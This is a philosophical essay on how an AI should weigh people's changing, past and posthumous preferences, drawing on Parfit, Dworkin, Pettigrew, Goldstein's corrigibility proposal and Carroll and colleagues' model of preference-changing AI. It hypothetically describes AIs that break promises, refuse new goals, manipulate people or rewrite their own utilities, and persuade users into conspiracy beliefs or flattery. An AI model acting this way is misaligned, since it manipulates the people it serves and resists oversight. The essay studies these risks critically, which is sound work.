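Many preferences can lapse without making anyone worse off. Parfit's example is wanting to swim when the moon rises, but only if one still wants to by then. He calls such a desire conditional on its own persistence. An AI that had promised the swim could drop it without doing wrong if the person no longer wanted to go. Other desires are not conditional in this way. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train, hearing about her ambitions and strongly wanting her to succeed, even though he knows the desire won't last.

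Unconditional desires that a living person has lost pose a difficulty. Suppose a man works for fifty years to save Venice and pays regularly into a fund for it, then finds a new passion and stops caring. If a desire counts the same whenever he has it, and counts for more the longer he holds it, it could be irrational for him to stop paying. One reply is that he can ignore desires he lost because he changed his mind about what is worthwhile. But between the ages of 7 and 24, what Parfit wanted most was to be a poet, and he stopped wanting to write poems without ever coming to think poetry less worthwhile. Most of us would find it hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write them.

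This is a good argument against giving past preferences full weight, but Parfit also uses it against people who ignore past desires and still insist that future ones count. If a man can ignore what he used to want because he doesn't want it now, why must he provide for what he will want but doesn't want yet? This challenge doesn't apply to U′, but only because U′ gives no weight to past or future desires.

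*Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (Heathwood 2006) describes someone who has always wanted rock and roll on his fiftieth birthday, but whose taste changes to easy listening a week before. Playing him rock and roll would force on him something he no longer wants. Brandt came to think that no theory of welfare based on desires could handle such changes, and abandoned the approach. Heathwood's remedy is to count a desire as satisfied only if the person gets the thing while wanting it. He adds that past desires are often good evidence of what someone wants now. If the AI can't reach Nora, it should therefore presume that she still wants her orchard.

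In *Prudence*, Bricker takes the opposite view, that a prudent person tries to get what he wants, has wanted or will want. Sarch defends a closely related account of welfare and suggests that we resist it because we experience our present selves far more vividly than we remember our childhood selves, and so care more about our present selves. But this doesn't show that favouring our present selves makes our lives as a whole go better.

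It matters that someone else would be enforcing the old preference. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and doesn't mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale but now mildly favours one. If only the strength of a preference matters, Tom should keep the house to satisfy a wish nobody has any more. Rønnow-Rasmussen finds it counterintuitive to frustrate a living person for the sake of a preference she no longer has.

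Krister Bykvist's position lies between these. He argues for neutrality between times, so a preference doesn't lose weight merely by being past, but he also wants us to respect a person's autonomy at each particular time. As Sarch presents the view, a preference about some period needs support from the person's preferences during that period. The sceptic's old wish lacks this support once he asks for the priest. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries, and being married if he doesn't. Bykvist concludes that your feelings about a life matter to prudence only if you would have them while leading it, so you can ignore what you would think of it from a different life. This is sensible advice for someone choosing his own future, but it would be a poor rule for an AI that had talked Nora out of her orchard, because we would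 want to know how she would have felt without its influence.

### Wishes about what happens after death

After Nora's death, nobody can object on her behalf or change her mind for her. The philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg argued in the 1980s that events after a person's death can harm her. Asker (2024), in *Posthumous Harm and Changing Desires*, states the principle behind such views: an event harms someone if she wants something to be true and the event makes it false. On this principle, a husband harms his late wife if she wanted her ashes scattered on her favourite mountain and he flushes them down the toilet.

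One objection is that once the woman is dead, there is nobody left to harm. Pitcher answered that the harm is to the woman while she was alive, because she was worse off all along if her wish was going to fail. This does not require backward causation. Similarly, if the world ended during the next president's term, the current president would already be the second-to-last, although nobody could know it yet.

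Heathwood holds that satisfying a dead person's desires adds nothing to her welfare. Parfit thinks both sides of the question are defensible. If a man works for fifty years to save Venice and a flood destroys it after his death, we can defend saying that his life goes worse, and we can defend denying it. Denying it is harder for a preference utilitarian, because a preference can be satisfied without anyone feeling satisfied.

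Giving the preferences of the dead the same weight as those of the living also has difficulties. Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines a choice between two worlds. One contains living beings who get the pleasant experiences they want. The other has no life but contains everything its dead inhabitants had wanted to exist. If the dead wanted these things strongly enough, equal weight implies that we should choose the lifeless world. This seems a good reason to give the preferences of the dead less weight, but not to ignore them.

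Asker's main contribution is to distinguish abandoning a desire from losing it through death or sudden cognitive impairment. David Boonin had argued that playing easy listening to the man on his birthday benefits him with respect to the rest of his life but, if his old wish was unconditional, harms him with respect to his life as a whole. Asker replies that this won't satisfy anyone who thinks that, because the man changed his mind, he isn't harmed at all. Asker defends the view that a desire stops counting when its owner abandons it, but not when she dies still holding it.

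This fits the first three of Nora's cases well. The promise lapses if she changes her mind but still holds if she dies. It doesn't fit the fourth, because Asker counts any change of mind as abandonment, whether conscious or subconscious. If the AI talks Nora out of caring, she has abandoned her desire in this sense, so we need a further condition about who caused the change.

### Instructions for a mind that no longer understands them

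Dementia is harder to classify, since the patient is alive and has preferences but may be unable to understand the ones she used to have. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. Suppose that years earlier she had signed an advance directive, a set of instructions for her doctors to follow if she could no longer decide for herself. In it, she refused treatment for any life-threatening illness besides Alzheimer's. Now she has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

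Dworkin thought the doctors should respect the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole by their own values. Margo can still enjoy things, but he thought she could no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her earlier view still applied. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this would let a contented patient die for the sake of values that mean nothing to her now. She added that people who sign such documents may have little idea what living with dementia will be like.

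In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska argued, against Dworkin, that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, as opposed to merely wanting them, even if they no longer grasp their lives as a whole. A man who thinks it matters to help other patients has a value of his own, and overriding it to follow an old document would not respect his autonomy.

An AI that follows U′ would give Margo the antibiotics in every version of the case where she wants to go on with her day. It would reach Dresser's conclusion, which may often be right, without considering any of her reasons. *Cognitive Transformation, Dementia, and the Moral Weight of Advance Directives* reports that clinical practice already favours the preferences patients express after the onset of dementia, while the standard view among philosophers favours the directive. The paper defends the clinical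 practice, arguing that dementia transforms a person's outlook and that the resulting changes of preference are legitimate.

*Remaining True to Ourselves* offers a test that an AI might be able to apply. A person's current values normally have authority because they are her latest revision of her earlier ones. But if she can no longer understand her former values, she hasn't revised them, so they still help define her interests, as far as they remain relevant to her life. The middle-aged Russian understands socialism and has rejected it, so by this test his present view has authority. Margo may not understand what she once valued, so her old values would still help define her interests. The test seems less useful for people whom an AI has persuaded to change their values, since they may understand their old values well and be able to explain, in the AI's own words, why they gave them up.

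### What present people lose

If people expect an AI to break its promises to them after they die, that expectation affects them long before they die. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* reproduces a thought experiment of McMahan's about a woman in the very early stages of Alzheimer's who has devoted her life to creative intellectual work. She thinks living on with dementia would be worse than ceasing to exist, but accepts that her life is worth living as long as she remains competent. She can enjoy those years if she trusts that her advance directive will be followed, but if she knows that an AI will ignore it, she may think she has to kill herself while she still can.

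The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government would rather nobody built on a flood plain, and announces that it won't protect houses there. If people build anyway, its best option is then to put up dams and levees. People foresee this and build. A government that always does what is best from that point on can therefore end up with a worse result than one that follows a fixed rule.

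Nora's case has the same structure if she loses 10 points by working for a year, everyone else gains 30 from the repaired dam, and the houses are worth 18.

| What happens | Nora | Other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses, and the AI builds on the orchard | −15 | 18 | 3 |
| She repairs the dam, and the AI keeps its promise | −10 | 30 | 20 |
| She repairs the dam, and the AI breaks its promise | −25 | 48 | 23 |

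Once Nora has repaired the dam, the AI gains 3 points by breaking its promise. Nora can predict this, so she refuses, and the outcome is the one in the first row. This leaves her 5 points worse off, and other people 12 points worse off, than if the AI could make a promise she believed.

Nobody's preferences change in this example, so the fixed-date rule, U″, wouldn't prevent the loss. An AI with a stable goal will still break promises if it decides each case afresh. Under U′, it will also break some promises that it would have kept under a stable goal. When the houses are worth only 12 points, an AI that kept counting Nora's 15 would leave the orchard alone for the full fifty years, but under U′ the orchard is safe only while she lives.

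### Three ways to make an AI keep its word

One reply is that living people want the AI to keep its promises, so U′ already gives it a reason to. Some want this for its own sake, and others because they hope to make bargains of their own. A commenter on *What we owe the past*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought societies probably function more smoothly if people can expect others to make some effort to carry out their wishes after they die. The commenter saw this kind of practical benefit as the main reason to respect past people's preferences.

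This would protect many promises, but not reliably. After Nora's death, the AI keeps the orchard only if living people's preference that it keep its word is worth more than 12 points. That preference might be strong enough for a beloved engineer but not for somebody they disliked, and a promise is most useful to people who can't count on being popular. Concern about trust also gives the AI no reason to keep a promise that nobody else knows about. Philosophers have long used such a case, a promise made to a dying man on a desert island, to test utilitarian accounts of promising.

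The AI could instead bind itself when it makes the promise. By the preferences people have at that time, making a promise that Nora believes is 17 points better than making no deal, so the AI has a good reason to offer her a guarantee. It could transfer the orchard to trustees it cannot replace, much as the Russian signed his document. This is far less drastic than adopting U″, because it settles only what happens to the orchard and leaves the rest of the AI's goal open to change.

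But a guarantee only works if the later AI can't get around it, and that AI would gain 3 points by doing so. The method is also open to abuse. An AI that judges by today's preferences would want them to govern the future, and it could use promises to achieve this. If the people of 2030 ask it to promise that nobody will ever alter anything they value, and it binds itself to that promise, it has adopted U″ through promises.

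In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a third possibility, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent carries out a plan because it adopted that plan, even if a fresh calculation would favour something else. Strotz's planners abandon their plans, plan around their own future choices or restrict those choices in advance. A resolute agent keeps to its plan while still free to abandon it, so it doesn't need trustees or a timer.

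The usual objection is that this is irrational when the time comes. The dam is already standing, so keeping the orchard gains the AI nothing that it now values. McClennen answers that resolute agents do better by their own standards because they can make bargains that others can't. His answer is convincing in Nora's case. Even after she has died, the townspeople have a dam worth 30 points to them, and if the AI had been untrustworthy, they would have had only houses worth 18. But his answer doesn't support every plan. If an AI resolutely kept the library for Anna, who will prefer a stadium tomorrow, her later self would get 2 points instead of the 10 that a foresighted planner would have given her, so she would have no reason to be glad that the AI was resolute.

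The objection about rationality matters less for an AI than for a person, because designers may be able to choose how an AI makes decisions. They could have it follow U′ except where it has made someone a promise. It would no longer follow U′ strictly, but people could make agreements with it. Limiting the exception to promises also excludes plans the AI made on its own, like the one for Anna's library, and lets the person who received a promise release the AI from it if circumstances change.

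Parfit notes that nobody can release us from a commitment to someone who has died. An AI that kept every promise forever would therefore accumulate obligations that no living person could cancel. Nora's promise, at least, expires after fifty years. Common-law courts faced a similar problem with wills, and traditionally let the dead control property for only about the lifetime of someone already alive plus twenty-one years.

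## Rules that give weight to past, present and future preferences

A promise protects only the person who received it. Designers could protect earlier and later preferences more generally by having the AI weigh preferences from many moments, rather than from a single one.

### Hanson's dealism

Robin Hanson's version, which he calls "dealism", has the AI weigh the preferences of every creature that ever has existed or ever could. In the comments on Wei Dai's post, he suggested thinking about how many creatures a moral rule includes in its implicit deal. His version is at one extreme, and a dictator who enforces whatever he wants at the moment is at the other. Hanson thought that including any fewer creatures than his version does might be a slippery slope. The designers would leave out possible creatures, then future ones, then animals, then maybe people with low IQs or without Western values,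 until the AI served only the designers and their friends.

Wei Dai asked whether such an AI should give equal weight to every logically possible utility function. A commenter, RobinZ, pointed out that the total would then be the same for every history, because each utility function has an opposite. If one possible creature rates the forest at 10 and houses at −4, another rates them at −10 and 4. Their ratings of each history add up to 0, as do those of every other such pair, so the AI has no reason to do anything. Wei Dai agreed and said his question had been rhetorical.

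The reply in Hanson's defence was that this makes the rule impotent, not wrong. To break the tie, the AI would create the creatures that existing creatures want to exist, and then satisfy their preferences. But this works only if existing creatures count for more than merely possible ones. The possible creatures' preferences then still cancel out, and existing creatures decide everything, including who comes next, which makes the rule very close to the current-preference rule, U′.

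Hanson gave creatures unequal weights, depending on what they can offer and who cares about them, as we saw with Lena. Wei Dai found this puzzling, because a deal sounds like cooperation and animals have little to offer. Hanson answered that deals can be lopsided. One commenter was happy to apply this to chickens, which had little to offer him besides their meat and no real way to threaten him, but he didn't think it sounded like utilitarianism.

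Hanson replied that the best deals look a lot like maximizing a weighted average of everyone's utilities. mattnewport thought the choice of weights mattered most. If they reflect what people can offer and credibly threaten, he wrote, the view is closer to realpolitik. He seems to be right, because a weighted average is utilitarian only if the weights don't depend on power. Wei Dai also doubted that the best deals always take this form. Suppose two equally powerful people want the same house, which is worth 10 points to whoever gets it. With equal weights, tossing a coin for the house scores 10, the same as giving it to either person, but two people making a deal would probably insist on the coin.

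The time at which we measure bargaining power also matters. Another commenter observed that once a very powerful AI exists, nobody else has anything to offer it or threaten it with, and concluded that all past, present and potential creatures should then count equally. The reply was that Hanson seemed to think people's weights would depend on how much they had helped to create the AI and how much the helpers cared about everyone else. For anyone born later, this differs little from the fixed-date rule, U″.

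### One person as a group of selves

The same approach may work better within a single life, where the parties share a body and a bank account. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew says he wrote a book on this after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might favour staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. He argues that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values.

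Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, sets out the rule he prefers. Whichever self is making the decision should use a weighted average of the utility functions of all the selves:

$$U_G(w) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,u_i(w)$$

Here $u_i$ is the utility function of self $i$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Anna rates the library at 10 and the stadium at 2 today, and will reverse those ratings tomorrow. If today's Anna has weight $\alpha$, the library scores $2 + 8\alpha$ and the stadium $10 - 8\alpha$. The AI builds the library if today's Anna has more than half the weight, and the stadium if she has less.

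As long as the weights stay the same, the AI's goal does too, and it has no reason to undo its own work. But in his book Pettigrew suggests giving a self more weight the closer its values are to those of the self who is deciding. Each day's Anna would then favour herself. If she gives herself 0.7 of the weight on both days, the library scores 7.6 today and the stadium 4.4, so a naive AI builds the library. Tomorrow keeping the library scores 4.4, while replacing it with the stadium scores 7.6 − 3 = 4.6, so the AI knocks the library down. This happens whenever each day's Anna gives herself more than eleven-sixteenths of the weight, as she does under U′, where she gives herself all of it.

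Averaging the preferences of past, present and future selves prevents time inconsistency only if the weights don't depend much on which self is deciding. Somebody then has to choose the weights without taking the viewpoint of any particular time, which is as hard as choosing which time's preferences to satisfy. Pettigrew asks whether every self must get some weight and whether past selves should get any. One reason to give past selves weight is that people benefit from their earlier efforts, as when a woman can afford a child because she spent her twenties saving for one.

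Voorhoeve objects to averages of this kind with the case of Paul, who has an artist's preferences for thirty years and then develops a banker's. If we weight preferences by how long Paul holds them, then ten years into his banking life, evening classes that revived his taste for art would still count as good for him, although he now sees no value in them. Averaging therefore only partly avoids the two faults it was meant to avoid, because Paul's good still depends partly on values he has given up, and his younger self had only part of the say over what he would become.

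### Are today's points worth the same as tomorrow's?

Adding up Anna's points also assumes that a point today equals a point tomorrow. A utility function represents one self's preferences equally well if we double all its numbers, because doubling changes neither the ranking nor any choice between gambles. But it does change the average. With equal weights, the two buildings tied at 6. If we double tomorrow's numbers, the library scores 4 tomorrow and the stadium 20, so the stadium wins by 11 to 7, even though Anna's preferences at each time are the same as before. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs has criticized Pettigrew's approach on these grounds, arguing that it needs a richer notion of utility than decision theory normally supplies.

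Voorhoeve describes how to construct a common scale. For each self, we set the worst possible life at 0 and the best at 1, and score every other life by finding a gamble between those two that the self considers equally good. With his artist's preferences, Paul thinks the best life is to be a successful artist, and the worst is to be a struggling artist with a banker's tastes. He would be indifferent between being a struggling artist who still loves art and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst, so his present life scores 0.8. He gives 0.3 to being a successful banker with a banker's preferences, but would give that life 1 if he became that banker.

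We can use these numbers to compare the preferences of different selves only because we decided that every self's best life is worth the same. A man who is mildly fond of everything gets as wide a scale as one who would die for his art. Memory doesn't help much either. A mother usually remembers that childbirth hurt but often can't recall how the pain felt, so she can't easily compare her earlier feelings with her present ones.

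Agreeing on a scale also wouldn't settle which preferences to judge by. Becoming a banker raises Paul's score from 0.8 to 1 if we judge each life by the preferences he has while leading it, but lowers it to 0.3 if we judge by his present preferences. Voorhoeve thinks the first method neglects Paul's interest in shaping his own preferences. An AI that used it would have a reason to help Paul become a banker even if he dreaded becoming that sort of person.

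### An AI that accepts a new goal

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Pettigrew's average to the AI's own goal. He wants an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people change its goal. In his example, an AI gets 1 point per paperclip and has made 500 paperclips. If it keeps this goal, it will make 500 more. Its designers offer to replace the goal with one that gives 10 points per staple. With the new goal, it will make 500 staples.

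| Option | Points by the present goal | Points by the later goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept the staple goal | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

An AI that judges by its present goal refuses, because 500 is less than 1,000. An AI that averages the two accepts, but only because a staple is worth more than 3 points. At 1 point each, accepting would average only 500, and the AI would refuse. Goldstein calls giving staples such a high value "sweetening" the new goal, and adds that the AI must also trust the designers to install the goal they promised.

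But an AI that would accept new goals because they yield more utility will also look for such goals. It may neglect making paperclips and try to rewrite itself so that each one is worth 10 points, or manipulate people into rewriting it. Pettigrew noticed in his book that people face a similar problem. A person who gave equal weight to her past, present and future preferences would often have to pick whichever career best moulds her values to fit it. If the utility function belongs to Anna instead of the AI, changing it in this way means making her easier to please.

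Goldstein's first remedy follows Pettigrew in giving less weight to extreme later goals. The AI is indifferent between its two options if the present goal has weight $\lambda$ and

$$500\lambda + 5{,}000(1-\lambda) = 1{,}000$$

This makes $\lambda$ about 0.89. If staples were worth 100 points each, it would have to be about 0.99. Goldstein considers his approach more general than earlier work on making an AI indifferent to shutdown, because it covers any change of goal. However, the right weight depends on the numbers, so designers would have to recalculate it for every new goal. An AI with exactly this weight is also only indifferent, like one that receives Armstrong and O'Rourke's compensation.

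Goldstein's other remedy is to let future goals count only for actions that take little effort. Accepting an offer takes little computation, while manipulating people takes a lot, so the AI would judge manipulation by its present goal alone and gain nothing by it. He acknowledges that the AI might still try to manipulate people constantly through many small, innocent-looking actions, and suggests combining the two remedies so that these small gains aren't worth having. But a superintelligence might be able to change someone's mind with a single sentence, which would take it little effort.

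The proposal also gives no weight to the AI's past goals. Goldstein chose this because an AI that still gave some weight to its old goals would limit how far people could change its goals. Ignoring past goals makes the AI easier to correct, but it doesn't help Nora, whose orchard depends on what the AI promised her years ago.

### A model in which the AI can change the person

Carroll and colleagues compare a wider range of rules by putting them in one model. The usual model of reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process (MDP), has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. Their Dynamic Reward MDP adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states that the person can be in:

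$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how someone evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so in this model an AI that only misinforms Anna about the library may give her a new reward function. The transition function $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1} \mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the probability of the next world state and cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action.

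A policy is a rule that tells the AI what to do in every situation. If one policy is best by the preferences the person would have in every cognitive state they could reach, the AI can follow it without deciding which state's preferences should count. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

The main example is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Initially, Bob values each exposure at −100 and wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. But a single exposure turns him into one, and he then values each further exposure at 100 and wants the AI to continue. If the AI stops, he returns to his original state. No policy satisfies both his original preferences and those he has as a conspiracy theorist.

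Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for the AI. In the table, $r_\theta(t)$ is the reward for step $t$ as judged from cognitive state $\theta$, and $\pi_{noop}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. The last column gives the score for exposing Bob at each of three steps, assuming he starts in his original state and doing nothing scores 0.

| Objective | What the AI maximizes, on average | Exposing Bob three times |
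|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$ | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta_H}(t)$, where $\theta_H$ is his last state | 300 |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta_0}(t)$ | −300 |
| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{noop})\, r_\theta(t)$ | −300 |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta_t}(t)$, if his cognitive states develop as they would under $\pi_{noop}$ | Forbidden |
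| Myopic reward | $r_{\theta_t}(t)$ for the present step only | −100 at the first step |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t r_{\theta^*}(t)$, where $\theta^*$ is a state the designers trust | −300 or 300 |
| ParetoUD | No single sum; every reachable $\theta$ must accept the policy | Forbidden |

Real-time reward is the running total described earlier. The AI accepts Bob's first −100 because his new self's later rewards will outweigh it. Final reward has a more attractive rationale, since people often judge events better in retrospect. But it ignores the earlier Bob's preferences, so the AI would convert him even if it had only one step. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to the standard way of training chatbots. People rate answers after reading them, so a model can learn to win them over by flattery.

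Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out well. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one, and if he recovers anyway, the AI converts him back. Initial reward can also lead people away from the preferences it serves, as happened to Derek, the reluctant poet.

Natural shifts reward is meant to prevent lock-in by using the preferences people would have developed without the AI. This gives up any improvement that only the AI could bring about, and it doesn't help Derek either. With privileged reward, the designers pick the cognitive state they consider correct. This is fine if they pick well, but it means that they have decided for themselves which preferences should count. Even a good choice can lead the AI to move someone further from the chosen state.

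The constrained objective forbids any influence on how Bob's cognitive states develop, but in most of the paper's examples it permits only inaction. A myopic AI can't plan a long persuasion campaign, but it may still do immediate harm. In the paper's clickbait example, a misleading headline gets the highest reward at the next step but leaves users disillusioned afterwards. An AI that looked further ahead would avoid it. Carroll and colleagues mention that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

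### Why a longer horizon can favour influence

The paper's only numbered theorem concerns real-time reward. It covers simple cases in which a person has two possible reward functions, the AI's actions have deterministic results, and a change from the first reward function to the second is irreversible. If the AI could earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the change, judged by the new function, than the most it could average without the change, judged by the original, then every optimal policy changes the person's reward function over a long enough horizon.

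This is because the AI loses points for the change once and gains points at every later step. For example, if the AI loses 100 points by persuading someone, but then gains an extra point a day because she is easier to please, its total gain exceeds the loss after 100 days. The theorem precisely answers DanielLC's question about changing preferences for these cases, since it shows when changing them is the better strategy. It doesn't cover changes that can be undone, like Bob's, although the AI has a similar incentive there.

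Shortening the horizon isn't a reliable remedy. It rules out manipulation that takes many steps and can remove the incentive for slower kinds. But it also leaves out the later harms of influence, as with clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no general choice of horizon removes every incentive for influence.

### Letting every possible self object

ParetoUD is the authors' own proposal, and "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if every reachable cognitive state expects it to be at least as good as doing nothing:

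$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{noop}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

The AI may still influence people, but only if all their possible selves accept the result. It chooses a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass this test, meaning that no other policy that passes would be better for one self without being worse for another.

Suppose Anna's town has an empty lot that she would rate 5 on both days. The stadium is worse than the empty lot by today's values, and the library is worse by tomorrow's, so under this test the AI may build neither. It could build a park that she would rate 6 on both days. Averaging the two days equally would not favor the park over either building, since all three score 6. The test therefore protects whichever Anna would have lost out, but it leaves the lot empty if she doesn't think of a park.

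In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes. Inaction always passes because it is as good as itself. When a person's possible selves disagree strongly, it may be the only policy that passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers in this position should ask whether to build the system at all.

The test may be even more restrictive for a powerful AI, because it covers every cognitive state the AI could bring about, even ones it never would. If the AI could persuade Anna to hate parks, that possible Anna could veto the park too. So the better an AI is at changing minds, the less the test allows it to do. We could limit the veto to selves that arise in acceptable ways, but then we would need to say which ways are acceptable, which the test was meant to avoid.

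It also depends on what counts as doing nothing. This is fairly clear for an assistant that can stay silent, but not for an AI that already runs a hospital, where patients would die if it stopped acting.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. If designers have the AI act only where it unambiguously adds value, they risk favouring inaction. If they instead decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, they risk getting this wrong. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI already knows people's reward functions and how these change, so better data about preferences wouldn't remove the difficulty. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of changing selves.

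The examples are small and artificial, but they are enough to show that none of the eight objectives is safe in every setting. They don't show how often each would fail with real people, or whether another objective could do better.

### Whether the person would endorse the change

We can't tell from the numbers alone that the influence in Bob's case is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence with the same numbers can seem desirable if the story is different. For instance, an AI might talk a man who hates exercise into running, and he might come to love it, so his rewards could also go from −100 to 100. Most of us would judge the two cases differently, and the difference seems to lie in how the change came about or in what the person would think of it if he understood it.

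The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed a test for nudges. An influence passes if the people it affects know how it worked and, by their own standards, approve of both the influence and the decision it led to. Pettigrew describes a counterexample in which he is firmly opposed to adopting a child, and his government covertly pushes him into it with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He comes to love the child so much that he is glad when he learns what the government did. The influence passes the test, but it hardly respected his autonomy.

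Asking people beforehand whether they endorse their later preferences is too strict a test, because someone who doesn't want children may not endorse the preferences he would have as a parent, even if nobody manipulated him into becoming one. We could also ask which preferences he would prefer to have. Pettigrew replies that these higher-order preferences often change along with ordinary ones. In his example, a man prefers to value his friends and his volunteering most before he adopts a child, but afterwards he would prefer to be a devoted father.

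Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) relies on the judgment of people who don't exist yet and may never exist. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and would act where those wishes agree. Kutta had this proposal in mind when he wrote that people's current preferences already include everything worth considering.

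Carroll and colleagues treat extrapolating people's idealized preferences as a case of privileged reward, because the designers have to decide which idealized version of people to trust. Voorhoeve's example suggests a further problem. He defines Paul's preferences, as an artist and as a banker, as the ones Paul would have after ideal reflection, calm and with all the relevant information. They still conflict, so the AI would get different results from extrapolating Paul's preferences at thirty and at sixty. A defender could answer that well-informed people agree more than this example supposes, which may be true of disputes about what works but is harder to believe about whether to give one's life to painting or to finance. And if the AI acts only where wishes agree, it may be as inactive as one that follows ParetoUD.

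### Whether the change was legitimate

Nora Ammann, in *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change*, argues that because people's values are malleable, AI alignment needs a way to tell legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones. On this approach, the process of change matters, not only the resulting values. This would explain why we object to the government in Pettigrew's example even though he is grateful to it.

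Voorhoeve's examples of processes that might discredit a later preference are coercion, oppression, the subversion of someone's cognitive capacities, and an unduly limiting environment. These would cover much of what an AI might do to people, but not gentler methods. To get Anna to prefer the stadium, an AI could introduce her to friendly football fans and tell her only true things about sport. Nobody would have coerced or deceived her, and each step might look like ordinary kindness. To count this as illegitimate, we would have to consider why the AI chose those steps, and perhaps what else it could have shown her.

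A test of legitimacy also doesn't settle what an AI should do after a legitimate change. Voorhoeve assumes that Paul became a banker through the company of friends or the passage of time, without manipulation, and still can't find a satisfactory way to measure Paul's welfare by his preferences. The test can rule out some preferences, but the AI still has to weigh the ones that remain.

Carroll and colleagues suggest improving their model by letting a reward function evaluate the change from one reward function to another. Bob could then say directly that he doesn't want to be turned into a conspiracy theorist, instead of only giving the videos low marks. But the later Bob could approve of the same change, and the designers would again have to choose between the earlier and later Bob.

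### Goods and roles instead of preferences

Voorhoeve concludes that we should look for a measure of welfare other than preference satisfaction. He suggests a list of goods that people with different values can recognize as important parts of a good life. It includes health, leisure, wealth, job satisfaction, the development of one's capacities, a life of one's choosing with family and friends, and success in one's main endeavours. He would also include whatever helps people keep or develop the tastes and aims they want to have.

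For an AI, this has a clear advantage over a goal of satisfying preferences. If Anna is ill, the AI can't raise her score for health by persuading her to enjoy being ill. Its goal also doesn't change whenever somebody is born or changes their mind. But "success in one's main endeavours" brings back some of the incentive to change what people want, since an AI could raise that score by persuading people to attempt easier things.

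The usual objection to such lists is that they give everyone the same goods with the same weights, whatever people think. A monk may not want the wealth that the list counts in his favour. Voorhoeve replies that this objection would be serious if a measure based on preferences could fully respect each person's view of her own good, but none can, because preferences change. A list of this kind may be as close as we can get. This seems a fair answer for public policy, where officials need a common standard for measuring welfare. It is less reassuring if a very powerful AI enforces the list, because somebody must still choose the goods and their weights, and people may later disagree with those choices.

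Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that designers should instead align an AI with standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards. We already judge human professionals by the standards of their roles. For example, a doctor should try to persuade a patient to stop smoking, but shouldn't use the appointment to change the patient's politics, even if the patient would be happier for it.

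Roles therefore help answer the question that the eight objectives left open, because they can specify which kinds of influence are acceptable without a theory of which self is right. They are most convincing for an AI with a limited job. An AI that decides what a whole society will look like in fifty years has no human counterpart whose standards it could adopt.

The standards also need revising as people change, but it is unclear whose agreement should count, and when. Teo, who is born in 2050, can't take part in negotiations held in 2030. If the people of 2070 may renegotiate, Teo can take part, but an AI that has influenced their preferences for forty years will also have influenced the terms they ask for.
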